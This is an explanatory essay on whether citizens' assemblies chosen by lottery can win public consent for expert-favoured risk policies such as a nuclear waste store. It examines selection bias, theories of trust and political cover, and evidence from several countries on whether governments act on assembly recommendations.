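# Citizens' assemblies and public consent for contested risk policy

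## What a citizens' assembly is and what it is asked to legitimize

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually between 40 and 200, chosen by lottery to study a public question over several sessions and vote on recommendations. It is a large type of mini-public, a term for any group of citizens chosen by lottery to deliberate on a public question, from a jury of a dozen to an assembly of several hundred. The idea goes back to ancient Athens and has been revived in modern democracies. In *Citizen participation and deliberation*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, counts 716 deliberative processes of this general kind in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023.

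Suppose a government's geologists advise it to bury the country's nuclear waste under one particular district, and most specialists agree. This is an expert-favoured policy, meaning one that most of the relevant experts recommend, whatever the public thinks of it. The policy would soon burden identifiable people, and its benefit would be the absence of an accident. Ministers expect lawsuits and blockades, and they know that pressing on regardless can provoke a revolt like France's yellow-vest movement, which began over fuel taxes and led President Macron to launch a climate assembly in 2019. So they look for a decision-making process that the people who lose out might accept.

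According to the OECD's *Innovative citizen participation*, deliberative processes can both help policy makers take hard decisions on contentious problems and raise trust, "when done effectively". The OECD also urges governments to hold more of them, so this is an advocate's claim, and it depends heavily on the proviso.

### From question to reply

The commissioning authority, meaning the government, parliament or company that convenes the assembly, first sets the question. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who compared 289 deliberative processes for the OECD in 2020, advise it to share a dilemma and its trade-offs with the members rather than sell them a solution. They also reprint a checklist from the Kettering Foundation, an American research body, of issues that are unfit for public deliberation. The list includes purely technical problems, cases where the authority has already settled on an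 answer and wants a "rubber stamp", and cases where it has its own approach to advocate.

The minister with the geologists' report comes close to failing that test. One way to avoid the problem is to fix the goal and leave the means open. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) recounts how the French government asked the 150 members of its citizens' assembly how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice", not whether to cut them. Whatever the question, an assembly's answer is nearly always advisory.

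Organisers then choose the members by lottery, most often in two draws. They first send invitations to thousands of randomly picked people or households, and those who say yes form a pool of volunteers. The second draw, called stratified selection, takes people from this pool using quotas, so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education and region. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found the two-stage method in 59% of cases. Another 22%, including the Irish assemblies, recruited in a single stage, mostly through a polling company.

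The members then study the issue. Assemblies in the OECD's data met for 18.8 days on average, spread over 47 weeks, which leaves time for background papers, lectures, site visits and many questions. Experts attended 79% of the processes for which the OECD had records of the learning phase, but members could request information or invite their own speakers in only 35%. That is low for an important safeguard, since whoever picks the speakers can tilt the result without breaking any rule. The volume of material can also be a problem. The Irish assembly on abortion received 13,075 outside submissions, and its secretariat circulated a random sample of 300 to the members.

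Between lectures, the members talk in small groups, each with a facilitator who should have no stake in the outcome, and bring the results back to the full assembly. The OECD's glossary distinguishes this from debate, where people try to win, and from bargaining, where they trade concessions. Members are supposed to weigh evidence and look for a position that most of them can at least accept. Assemblies use small groups because not everyone is comfortable speaking to a full hall, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out.

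The next step is drafting the recommendations, which members often do themselves. In Ireland's assembly of 2016–18, however, the secretariat wrote the report and the members checked it, while in France legal experts helped turn the members' ideas into text fit for parliament. Members then vote, and a common rule of thumb is that around 80% of them must be able to live with a recommendation. Agreement tends to be high. Kyi and colleagues cite research by Lage and co-authors in which three quarters of proposed policies won the backing of more than 90% of members.

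Last, the authority replies. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė hold that it owes the members a response with reasons but need not accept their proposals. An authority honours a recommendation when it carries out the proposal in full or in a closely similar form.

### Who gets a seat

The claim that an assembly is a small copy of the country depends on the lottery that selects its members. In an invented example, an authority invites 30,000 people, 4% volunteer, and the organisers fill 100 seats from the resulting pool of 1,200. If 30% of the population has a degree and graduates volunteer at three times the rate of everyone else (7.5% against 2.5%), the pool contains 675 graduates and 525 others. A simple random draw would then give graduates about 56 of the 100 seats.

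A quota of 30 graduates corrects for graduates' higher rate of volunteering. Graduates in the volunteer pool have a 4.4% chance of a seat, compared with 13.3% for non-graduates. As a result, one in 300 invited people gets a seat in both groups.

The example can also include trust in the government to handle risk, a trait for which nobody sets a quota. In both education groups, half the people have this trust, and they volunteer twice as often as the half who do not.

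| Group | Invited | Volunteer rate | In the pool | Expected seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates who trust | 4,500 | 10% | 450 | 20 |
| Graduates who distrust | 4,500 | 5% | 225 | 10 |
| Non-graduates who trust | 10,500 | 3.3% | 350 | 46.7 |
| Non-graduates who distrust | 10,500 | 1.7% | 175 | 23.3 |
| All | 30,000 | 4% | 1,200 | 100 |

The assembly has the right number of graduates, but about 67 of its members trust the government, whereas an assembly that matched the country would have 50. Adding quotas for age, sex and region would not correct this if the two-to-one ratio holds within every subgroup.

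A quota on trust itself would correct the number of distrustful members, provided that the organisers knew the true national share and the volunteers answered honestly. Volunteers have some reason not to, since in this example a graduate who hides her degree triples her chance of a seat. Even with honest answers, the 50 distrustful members would still come from the 400 distrustful people who volunteered to spend their weekends on a government project. Another 14,600 distrustful people received the same letter and did not volunteer, and a quota cannot make the members resemble them.

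Real pools have the same problem. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual rate of volunteering at 2 to 5%. It examines Climate Assembly UK, whose organisers wrote to 30,000 households with an estimated 60,000 eligible residents and got 1,715 volunteers for 110 seats. The organisers asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change. People "not at all concerned" were due 6.5 seats by their share of the population, but the pool contained only four. For a mini-public on pandemic policy in Finland, described in *Expert hearings in mini-publics*, organisers sent 6,000 postcards and got 163 volunteers, and 74 people took part on the day.

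Better software has made the second draw fairer. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) examined a pool of 1,727 people for 110 seats, where the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The older algorithm gave the unluckiest volunteers a chance of at most 0.03%, and theirs raised the minimum to 2.6%. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) instead pick at random among all the panels that satisfy the quotas, which is equivalent to redrawing names until a panel meets them. When they removed one set of quotas, such as age, their panels were more likely than those of the earlier fair algorithms to meet those quotas by chance. Both methods select only from people already in the pool.

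The algorithm in the 2020 paper is designed to correct for unequal rates of volunteering. It gives each volunteer a weight of 1/*q*, where *q* is the estimated probability that a person with her traits volunteers when invited. If the estimates are right, everyone in the population has nearly the same chance of a seat. In the example above, a trusting graduate (*q* = 10%) would get weight 10 and a distrustful one (*q* = 5%) weight 20, and the skew would vanish. But organisers must estimate *q* from traits on record. If they know only education, both graduates have an estimated *q* of 7.5% and the same weight, so the two-to-one skew remains. Flanigan and colleagues concede that no algorithm can guarantee anything to a person who would always refuse.

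A moderate skew of this sort may not matter much for many questions, but it does for the waste store, because the people least likely to volunteer for a government process could well be those whose resistance the government fears.

### Three things that go by the name of legitimacy

Ministers who say that an assembly will make a decision "legitimate" could mean any of three things. The first is that the procedure deserves acceptance, which philosophers call normative legitimacy. They settle this by argument, asking whether the chances of selection were fair, whether the evidence was balanced and whether the assembly had any right to speak on the matter. The second is perceived legitimacy, which is how far people regard a decision as fairly made and binding on them, whether or not they like it. Researchers measure this with surveys. The third is public consent, the willingness of the wider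 public (everyone who did not sit in the assembly), including those who lose by a policy, to let it stand. Consent is weaker than support, so a resident who votes against the waste store and writes angry letters about it, but then lets the lorries pass, has consented.

In the district above the proposed store, an assembly could run impeccably and recommend the site, and most people, both nationally and in the district, could tell pollsters that the process was fair. Most residents could still blockade the road because a fair process does not make up for the lost value of their houses. They would not have consented, even though the procedure deserved acceptance and people saw it as fair.

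In another version, the organisers quietly leave out the one geologist who had doubts. Nobody notices, the survey answers are just as favourable, and the project goes ahead. The government then has perceived legitimacy and consent for a procedure that deserved neither. In yet another version, the residents call the assembly a stitch-up but look at the compensation on offer and let the store go ahead. A minister who cares only about getting the store built can accept either outcome, which is a large part of why people distrust ministers who convene assemblies.

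French survey data show a milder gap of this kind. Giraudet and colleagues report that more than 65% of respondents approved of each measure that the climate assembly's members put forward for a referendum. Of those who had heard of the assembly, 74% doubted that its members were representative. People liked the proposals and distrusted the body that made them. (Approving of a measure in a survey is also not the same as putting up with it once the bill arrives.)

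Some writers use "consent" in a stronger sense. Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies" that would agree to or refuse uses of personal data on behalf of everyone affected, so the members' agreement would count as the consent of people who did not take part. Public consent in the weaker sense has to come from those people themselves.

### Neighbouring procedures, and the dispute

An opinion poll records what people currently think, mostly about things they have had no reason to study, and each respondent answers alone. Members of a citizens' assembly study a question for weeks and then answer it together. A poll and an assembly can therefore disagree on the same question without either being wrong, which makes it harder for a government to cite one as evidence against the other.

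A stakeholder consultation draws on people who volunteer or whom officials invite for their expertise or position. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė note that older, male, well-educated, affluent and urban people dominate open calls, along with the groups that have most to lose. A consultation on the waste store would mostly attract the district's residents and the nuclear industry. Officials would learn a lot about both groups but would not receive a joint answer.

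The deliberative poll is the type of mini-public most similar to a citizens' assembly. Its organisers also gather a random sample and supply information and experts, but they survey participants before and after instead of asking for joint recommendations. The average poll lasts 1.6 days. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* explains that if the sample is large enough and matches the population in attitudes as well as demographics, the final survey can be used to infer what everyone would think under the same conditions.

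*Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, which used the method, argues that the push for consensus in assemblies puts social pressure on members, and that most organisers neither record attitudes at the start nor use a control group. It gives France as an example, which is too harsh, because Giraudet and colleagues asked the French members about their values and their views on climate policy in the first session, and put the same questions to a sample of the population. The general criticism still holds, though, and it makes those very high rates of agreement harder to interpret.

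In a referendum, every voter has a say, including distrustful people and residents of the affected district, but voters don't have to learn about the issue first. Ireland has combined citizens' assemblies with referendums by putting some of the assemblies' recommendations to a national vote.

Where no such vote follows, a hundred or so people have to stand in for everyone else, and the literature that Giraudet and colleagues review is divided over whether they can. One view is that the public will accept a hard policy more readily once people like themselves have studied and endorsed it. A second view, based on the record so far, is that mini-publics have mostly had little effect and politicians have adopted only the recommendations they already liked. A third, whose best-known proponent is the philosopher Cristina Lafont, is that an assembly, however well run, cannot consent for people who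 took no part in its reasoning, and that relying on one is a "democratic shortcut" past them.

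## The case that assemblies can win public consent

James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, makes the most modest claim for bodies of this kind. As MacKenzie and Warren explain in *Two Trust-Based Uses of Minipublics in Democratic Systems* (2012), he offers the poll as a guide to informed public opinion. If participants came to accept a nuclear waste store, the government would learn that resistance softens with study, but the wider public would not have done that studying. Fishkin acknowledges this gap, writing that several hundred people speaking for a nation are different from the whole citizenry speaking for itself. Lafont quotes the remark at the head of an essay on the political uses of mini-publics.

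Anyone who thinks an assembly can win consent has to explain how its conclusions reach people who weren't there. The political theorists MacKenzie and Warren argue that because time is limited, even the keenest citizen can follow only a few of the collective decisions that affect her and leaves the rest to others. They don't regard this as a failing. A person may ignore nuclear waste policy because she is disgusted with politics, or because she has good reason to trust whoever is handling it. MacKenzie and Warren want institutions that make well-founded trust easier.

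In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that representative government was flawed in its original design, because its reliance on elections keeps even the best versions from empowering everyone equally (quoted in Equality by Lot, *The crisis of representative democracy*, 2021). She therefore defends representation by lot as a form of representation in its own right. Mansbridge, introducing a symposium on the book, links it to regulation. She says societies need more and more regulation as people's lives become more entangled, while the governments that must impose it are losing legitimacy in most countries.

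Advocates tend to conflate three explanations of how an assembly could bring the public to accept a policy, even though the three predict different things.

### The trusted proxy

*Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (Warren and Gastil, 2015) defines trust as a relation between two parties and a particular good. Trust is well founded when the trusted party shares the other's interests in the matter and is competent to handle it. A patient can usually assume both about her doctor because doctors are licensed and bound by professional rules. Politics has few such safeguards. Legislators and lobbyists know their subjects, but they interpret evidence to fit the positions they defend, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Voters without a party have less of a position to defend, but they also know less.

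Warren and Gastil classify political agents by their knowledge and motivated reasoning, and find none that combine high knowledge with little motivated reasoning. They propose the mini-public to fill this gap. A lottery mostly picks people without strong positions, organisers can exclude anyone with a financial or professional stake, and participants gain knowledge through a course of study.

One might reply that for an expert-favoured policy the public could simply trust the experts. Warren and Gastil think that it usually can. But they concede that a general distrust of institutions can undermine even robust systems of expert trust, and they give the controversies over vaccination as an example. A proxy would be most useful in just such a case. The chain then runs like this:

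1. A voter faces a proposal that she has no time to study.
2. She learns that an assembly of ordinary people has studied it, and roughly what they recommended.
3. She judges that the members are people like her, with no career or money riding on the answer.
4. She judges that they learned enough, perhaps because they gave up months of weekends to do it.
5. She sees that nearly all of them agreed, so she needn't wonder which half to follow.
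6. She accepts the proposal, or at least stops resisting it.

MacKenzie and Warren argue that the public should treat an assembly's narrow vote as a signal to look into the issue for itself. They also think that a deliberative poll gives the public no decision to trust, because it only adds up individual answers.

Some evidence for this comes from Oregon, where the state convenes panels of about two dozen voters to review ballot measures and prints each panel's one-page statement in the official voters' pamphlet. In 2010 one panel split over medical marijuana and another opposed mandatory minimum sentences 21–3. Preliminary research that MacKenzie and Warren cite suggests that both panels increased voters' knowledge, but that only the near-unanimous verdict helped voters decide.

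The best-known test took place in British Columbia. In 2004 the provincial government gave an assembly of 160 citizens ten months to review the electoral system, and promised a referendum on any alternative it proposed. More than 90% of members backed the single transferable vote, under which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. In the May 2005 referendum, 57.7% of voters supported the change, just short of the 60% that the law required.

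Most voters knew little about the new system. In survey research summarised by Warren and Gastil, Fred Cutler and co-authors found that the more people knew about the assembly, the more likely they were to vote yes. Roughly three fifths of voters were "distrustful populists" who mainly wanted to know whether the members were people like themselves. A more educated group also wanted to know whether the members were competent. By the second referendum, in 2009, the assembly had dropped out of public discussion, and the yes vote fell to 39%.

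The pattern fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than Warren and Gastil suggest. People who already wanted electoral reform had more reason to follow the assembly, so their support may explain why they knew about it, rather than the other way round. The fall in 2009 may also have had other causes. MacKenzie and Warren acknowledge in a footnote that Liberal Party supporters and undecided voters had warmed to the existing system in the meantime, and that the new ballot question named that system, which may have primed people to keep it. Electoral reform also doesn't lower the value of people's homes, as risk policy can.

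If the proxy works for risk policy, most of the people who object to a policy must know that an assembly considered it. People should be more likely to accept the policy if they know who the members were, and this effect should be strongest among those who distrust politicians. Acceptance should also be higher after a lopsided vote than after a close one, and it should fade as people forget the assembly.

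The first requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. Oregon mails its pamphlet to every registered household, yet only 40% of voters had heard of the panels in 2010 and 54% in 2014. Two thirds of those who had heard of them in 2014 read the statements, or about 36% of voters. Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, write that non-participants have merely heard that a mini-public took place, and may remember which way it went. That might just be enough, since a shortcut that required close study wouldn't save anyone time, but people would still have to believe that the members were like them.

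It is unclear whether the public trusts citizens' panels. In a 2014 online survey, 48% of Oregon voters rated the panels' judgement as good or very good, the same share as for criminal juries, against 36% for the state legislature and 19% for Congress. Outscoring Congress is weak evidence of trust, given how low its rating was. Már and Gastil's *Do voters trust deliberative minipublics?* found that the average respondent in three US states was uncertain or leaned towards distrust. Ballangé (2025), in *The Trust-Building Use of Minipublics in Times of Democratic Crisis*, argues that mini-publics depend on people's existing confidence in the system that authorises and responds to them. If so, people will be least willing to rely on an assembly's judgement when a government has convened it because nobody trusts the government.

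### The better proposal

An assembly could also win consent by changing the policy, even if the public does not trust the members or know about them. Members from different walks of life tell each other how a measure would affect them, then look for a version that most of them can live with. This usually means compensating or exempting those who would lose most. Fewer people then have a grievance when the policy takes effect, so fewer resist it.

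Suppose, in the waste-store example, that the district has 8,000 households and each stands to lose €15,000 on its home. That loss gives them a reason to block the road. Compensating them all would cost €120 million, or €30 for each of the country's 4 million households. Any finance ministry could work this out, so advocates of assemblies have to show that governments don't arrive at such packages on their own, either because organised interests drown out everyone else or because officials don't know which losses people mind most.

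Bohman, in the same volume as MacKenzie and Warren, illustrates the problem of missing knowledge with a study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Some of the groups left women out of their discussions. The women gathered the firewood, so they knew how much gathering the forest could stand and which trees needed protection. Groups that included both sexes were much more effective at enforcing the rules.

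The women in that example lived with the problem every day, but a national lottery mostly picks people who don't. If the waste-store district has 20,000 of the country's 10 million inhabitants, it would average 0.2 seats in an assembly of 100. Organisers could reserve places for residents, but MacKenzie and Warren want to keep people with a direct stake off the panel and hear them as witnesses, as a jury would. This makes the members more credible as proxies but leaves the panel without the people who know most about the burden.

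For new technologies, MacKenzie and Warren describe a version of this route that they call the anticipatory public. Agencies often have to make rules before most people have an opinion, and early choices are hard to undo. The only organised groups at that stage tend to be vested interests, so an agency that listens to existing opinion may well face a public dispute later. A mini-public can show it the objections in advance. Their example is biobanking in British Columbia, where researchers wanted to pool tissue samples from many patients and simplify the rules for getting permission to use them. MacKenzie and Warren expect that most people will never learn that such a panel met, and will judge the agency by how its policies turn out.

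If this explanation is right, an assembly's package will differ from the government's earlier plan in who pays, and people will prefer it even if they don't know where it came from. Support should rise most among those who would have lost most under the original plan. It should not rise if the government keeps the unpopular measure but drops the compensation. The French respondents who approved of the climate assembly's measures while doubting that its members were representative fit this explanation better than the proxy theory.

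### Political cover

Some policies stall because no party wants to be the one to propose them. MacKenzie and Warren give the example of American health care reform, where any particular plan mobilises intense opposition from those it would hurt, and this outweighs a larger but more diffuse public interest. The OECD sees a similar dilemma for elected politicians on climate change, where the costs come early and the gains late.

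An assembly would break the deadlock by letting politicians present an unpopular measure as the citizens' conclusion. A government hands over the question before anyone knows the answer, and the members, who don't face re-election, recommend the measure by a large majority. Opposition parties find it awkward to attack a group of ordinary voters, so they hold back their criticism or support the measure. With no party campaigning for repeal, opponents lack a leader, and the public has time to get used to the policy.

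Farrell and Suiter (2019), in *Reimagining Democracy*, describe how Irish political scientists built support for a citizens' assembly after the financial crash, when trust in the government had fallen from 46% to 10% within a year. They wanted it to act as a bridge between the people and their politicians. Parties proposed various forms of citizens' or constitutional assembly in their manifestos for the 2011 election, and that June the researchers ran a pilot, partly to show the new government how to keep its promise. Of the 150 people recruited, 100 turned up. The agenda included property taxes, water charges and student fees, all of which politicians would rather not be blamed for. Because academics organised the pilot, it could show that citizens would discuss such measures, but not that a government would use their answer to deflect blame.

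If assemblies give politicians cover, parties that had avoided an issue should take it up after the assembly reports, ministers should cite the members when they defend the policy, and rivals should not attack it at the next election. The public needs to know less than under the proxy theory, but voters still have to accept the excuse once the policy affects them. Ministers would also cite an assembly that recommended what they already wanted, so the informative cases are those where a government adopts something it had previously refused or avoided.

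Public authorities clearly find some use for these bodies. The OECD has counted 733 deliberative processes in 34 countries, including some outside its membership. The number of permanent processes, which recur under a law or settled practice, rose from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023. In member countries, the yearly number of processes peaked at 62 in 2021. Of the 148 that began between 2021 and 2023, 60 dealt with the environment and 103 were local or regional.

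The OECD takes the steady growth in the number of assemblies as a sign that authorities trust the method. They may, but the number is a poor measure of public consent. A process qualifies for the OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Database* (2023) if it meets for at least one full day, selects its members by stratified lottery and is sponsored by a public authority. None of these criteria covers how the wider public received the result, and the number would grow just as fast if governments were commissioning assemblies to delay decisions.

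### Can lay people judge technical risks?

All three routes assume that the members can form a sensible view of the subject. When Farrell and Suiter proposed their pilot, some critics doubted that ordinary citizens had the ability or time to handle complicated topics. Supporters usually answer that an assembly doesn't replace the experts. Geologists estimate how likely the waste is to leak, and the members decide whether that risk is worth bearing and who should bear it.

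Studies of actual panels offer some support. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) reports that earlier research has found members able to update their beliefs and produce reasoned analysis. For example, most members of an Oregon panel on sentencing said they arrived without a fixed position on a measure that had close to 70% public support. After five days of hearing advocates and neutral witnesses, they voted 21–3 against it. The panel's conservatives opposed it too, even though the Republican Party and most of the public favoured it.

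A research team that included Gastil observed the 2010 panels, analysed transcripts and checked the statements. The team rated the deliberation highly, and a repeat study in 2012 reached similar conclusions. The one weakness they found in 2010 was that the panels did not fully examine the value questions behind each measure. This is awkward for advocates, because value questions are the part of the job they most want to give to lay people.

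This research has other limits. A change of mind shows that members responded to what they heard, but a slanted list of witnesses could also change their minds. Warren and Gastil describe no control group for the sentencing panel, so we don't know how a second group of 24 would have voted. The knowledge gains they report come mostly from survey experiments and were measured among voters who read the panels' statements, not among the panel members. Several of the evaluators are also leading proponents of the method. None of the panels had to weigh a small chance of a very large disaster. The closest they came to technical risk was a 2014 review of labels for genetically modified food. For that review, Warren and Gastil report only that 67% of readers found the statement informative, which doesn't measure whether the panel got the science right.

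### The conditions advocates attach

These writers all want an assembly to have a clear mandate. MacKenzie and Warren explain that a panel with a vague topic is likely to repeat the public's vague views and produce nothing definite enough to trust. British Columbia's assembly, for example, had one subject and knew from the start what would happen to its recommendation.

They also want balanced evidence. Oregon's panels heard from both campaigns, then questioned neutral witnesses the members had requested. In surveys linked to pilot panels in Colorado and Phoenix, clear majorities wanted panels to hear from both campaigners and neutral witnesses. British Columbia opened its sessions to observers and put its learning materials online, so suspicious voters could check them. Such safeguards cost money, and organisers give them up when funds run short. To save money in 2014, Oregon cut each panel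 from 24 members to 20 and from five days to three and a half, and dropped the neutral witnesses.

The last condition is a duty to respond. Giraudet, Landemore and colleagues conclude from the French climate assembly that members should know in advance how the authorities will follow up their proposals. An advance promise matters most for the second and third routes, since a government that waits to see the recommendations can remove the compensation or decide it doesn't want the cover after all. British Columbia's promise of a referendum is about as firm as these commitments get, but politicians still set the 60% threshold that defeated the proposal.

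The public may not want the promise to go much further. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, by Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, reports experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which citizens were very reluctant to give mini-publics real power and favoured extra safeguards, such as larger panels or larger majorities.

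## The case that governments use assemblies and then sideline them

Political cover helps only governments that intend to act, but sceptics think assemblies are at least as useful to governments that don't.

### What it costs to ignore an assembly

Suppose the minister responsible for the nuclear waste announces a citizens' assembly. She immediately gets credit for listening. For the next year, she can answer every awkward question by saying that the members are still working and that she mustn't prejudge their conclusions. An election may take place before they report. If she is still in office and dislikes their recommendations, she can thank the members and do nothing, because the recommendations are only advisory.

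Assembly members can do little when a government sidelines them. A farmers' union that feels cheated can block roads, and a backbench MP can vote against the budget. Assembly members hold no office, have no constituency, and go home to different towns after the last session. Their lack of a political career is supposed to make them credible, but it also leaves them no way to punish a minister.

Suppose adopting a recommendation has political value *v* to a government before the assembly is taken into account, and the assembly adds *k*, either as cover for saying yes or as embarrassment for saying no. The government adopts the recommendation if *v* + *k* is above zero. Take four recommendations worth 5, 1, −2 and −8 to the government (the numbers are invented). If *k* is 0, it adopts the first two, so half of the recommendations become policy even though the assembly hasn't changed the government's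 mind. If *k* is 3, it also adopts the one worth −2. It adopts the one worth −8, which might be the waste store, only if *k* is above 8.

Sceptics believe that *k* is usually close to zero. If so, governments will adopt the recommendations they already liked and drop the rest. They will also avoid promising anything in advance, since breaking a promise is embarrassing. Real public anger at a government for ignoring an assembly would raise *k*. But even if *k* is zero, an assembly may have an effect by proposing something that the government likes but had never thought of.

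Versions of this argument predate the current wave of assemblies. Font, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking participation*, distinguish two. In the first, authorities act on proposals that fit what they already do. In the second, they act on whatever their leading politicians and officials want, which may include changing what they do. Both raise the suspicion that public participation mainly lends respectability to decisions insiders have nearly made.

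### What Spanish councils did with 555 proposals

Font and his co-authors also tested the suspicion by tracing what local authorities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid did with individual proposals from the public. They drew a stratified random sample of 40 participatory processes from between the 2007 and 2011 local elections, varying the region, town size, the town's experience of participation and the type of process. One had no surviving records, which left 39 processes in 25 municipalities.

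Some processes had produced over a hundred proposals, so the researchers followed at most 20 from each, or 611 in all. In 2014 they went through official documents, press reports and participants' blogs, and carried out 162 interviews with officials, politicians, participants and others. They counted a proposal as implemented only if the council had taken some action on it, not just promised to. They left out proposals on which two crucial informants contradicted each other.

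In the journal version of the paper, Font (2018), this leaves 555 proposals. Councils carried out 36% in full, changed or partly carried out about 32%, and rejected or never acted on the other 32% or so. Only three of the 39 processes had no proposals carried out in full, and only four had all of theirs carried out. Councils therefore did not ignore the public, and the interesting question is which proposals they chose.

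The table gives the chances of each outcome, in per cent, as Font estimated them from a regression on all the traits together.

| Trait | Rejected | Changed or partial | In full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians and officials both back it | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| Only one of them does, or neither | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| Low cost | 21 | 30 | 49 |
| High cost | 44 | 32 | 24 |
| Outside funding | 21 | 31 | 49 |
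| No outside funding | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| Fits existing practice | 24 | 33 | 42 |
| Challenges existing practice | 40 | 34 | 26 |
| Process met all three quality criteria | 23 | 31 | 45 |
| Process met none | 44 | 32 | 24 |
| Participatory budgeting | 19 | 30 | 51 |
| Other types of process | 36 | 34 | 30 |

Backing from inside the council was the strongest predictor. The town's size, wealth and past experience with participation made no detectable difference.

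Politicians and officials fully agreed with 78% of the proposals. Out of every 100 proposals, roughly 36 had their full joint backing and went through in full (46% of 78), and only about four went through in full without it (17% of 22). This crude calculation mixes raw shares with estimates from a model, but it suggests that the council wanted about nine in ten of the full successes anyway. Four may also overstate how many succeeded against the council's wishes. Font describes these proposals as running against the authority's expressed interests, but the category also includes proposals that one side backed, or that both backed with reservations.

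The figures could also exaggerate the role of inside support. The interviews took place three to seven years after the processes, and officials who carried out a proposal may well remember having liked it even if they didn't at the time. Font and his co-authors think the figures overstate how often councils complied, because the worst-run processes do not appear in the databases and many of the informants worked for the councils.

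The finding on process quality is harder to interpret. The researchers gave a point each for facilitators, outside experts and good information, and processes with all three did much better than those with none. They suggest that an authority that has paid for a good process has committed itself to responding. Councils may equally spend money on a process when they already intend to act on it. In that case, quality would help predict which governments will act, but it would not show that improving the process makes them more likely to do so.

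None of this is direct evidence about citizens' assemblies. The sample consisted of participatory budgets (in which residents decide how to spend a set sum), strategic plans, standing advisory councils and one-off consultations, and the analysis does not separate out any that chose participants by lottery. The proposals included a business incubator and a walking trail from a castle. Font and his co-authors doubt that councils would accept proposals as readily when the decisions are harder. A waste store is both costly and challenging, and their estimates for proposals of that kind support the doubt.

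### How to count what a government has adopted

The Spanish success rate is 36% if only full adoption counts and about 68% if partial adoption counts too. Partial adoption covers very different outcomes, including programmes that a council set up and then abandoned, a facility that it built in a quite different part of town, and an activity that residents wanted on weekdays but got at weekends. The residents who asked for the facility would probably consider the result less than half a success.

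The choice of method can greatly change how influential an assembly appears. Suppose an assembly makes ten recommendations, and the government adopts four unchanged and three in weakened form, and rejects three. A minister can say that 70% have become policy, a campaigner can reply that only 40% have, and a researcher who counts each partial adoption as half gets 55%. If three of the four unchanged recommendations and one of the weakened ones were already in the governing party's manifesto, only one full adoption and two partial ones might be due to the assembly. Its influence is then between 10% and 30%.

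Counting recommendations also treats them as equal. A government that creates a public information website but refuses a carbon tax would score 50% on a list of those two recommendations. Long lists make the count even less informative, because almost any government will be doing some of the things on a list of a hundred. The result also depends on when the count is made. Font expects that strategic plans would show higher implementation after ten years than after three to seven.

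The sceptics' case depends most on what the government would have done without an assembly, which nobody can observe directly. Earlier refusals by ministers are one clue, and another is whether the law follows details that only the assembly's members proposed. A government that adopts few of an assembly's proposals isn't always at fault. Font and colleagues point out that an authority may have sound reasons for rejecting a proposal, and that it is then crucial for the authority to explain them publicly.

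### Australia, Britain and Ireland

Julia Gillard, then Australia's prime minister, proposed a climate assembly in July 2010, four weeks before a general election. Its 150 members would have spent a year examining the case for a carbon price. Opponents and much of the press mocked the idea as a way of putting off a decision. The election left her without a majority, the Greens preferred a committee of politicians and experts, and she dropped the assembly before it met. Parliament passed a carbon price in 2011 and repealed it in 2014.

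The timing of Gillard's announcement fits the incentive argument, but that argument wouldn't lead one to expect how little credit she got for it. Voters can apparently recognize an announcement as a delaying tactic when a politician has an obvious reason to stall. Because the assembly never met, we can't tell whether she would have followed its advice.

Climate Assembly UK met between January and May 2020 and reported that September. Six House of Commons committees, not the government, commissioned it, so the ministers who could act on its recommendations had not asked for them. Its members backed ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030–35, and that November the government chose 2030 for most of these cars. However, the government had already announced in February that it would bring the date forward from 2040 to 2035 or earlier. In 2023 a different prime minister moved the date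 back to 2035.

Aviation policy is a better test, because the members asked for something the government did not want. A large majority favoured taxes that rise as people fly more often and further. The government introduced no tax on frequent flying. Its 2021 budget halved the duty on domestic flights and added a higher band for the longest flights, which one could generously count as partial adoption.

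The Irish parliament convened assemblies on biodiversity loss and on drugs, each with 99 members and a chair. The biodiversity assembly reported in April 2023 with 159 recommendations, including a referendum on giving nature constitutional rights. A parliamentary committee examined the report, and the government published a new national biodiversity plan in January 2024. Ireland had produced such plans before, so it is hard to tell how much of this one was due to the assembly. Ireland had not held the referendum by the general election of November 2024.

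The drugs assembly reported in January 2024 with 36 recommendations. The main one was that the state should treat possession for personal use primarily as a matter for the health services. Parliament set up a special committee, and in an interim report that October the committee favoured decriminalising possession. Its work ended when parliament was dissolved a few weeks later, and possession was still an offence. On both subjects, a committee seriously considered the assembly's recommendations, but the one that would have changed the most had not become law when the parliamentary term ended.

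### The Bundestag and its assembly office

Germany is the clearest case of an authority commissioning an assembly and then doing little with the result. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted in May 2023 to convene its first assembly, on nutrition. The 160 members met for three weekends and six online evenings, and delivered nine ranked recommendations in February 2024. The top recommendation was free lunches for all children. Others included an age limit for energy drinks and a requirement that shops pass on edible food they can't sell.

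The Bundestag's food and agriculture committee held public hearings on four of the assembly's nine recommendations, according to its progress report, *Sachstandsbericht des Ausschusses für Ernährung und Landwirtschaft* (2025). The health committee held one on a fifth, about meals in hospitals and care homes. Then the government's early collapse cut the parliamentary term short. The food committee's chair wrote that no majority could be found for anything beyond taking note of the assembly's report. He called it pure speculation whether some recommendations might have won cross-party support with more time.

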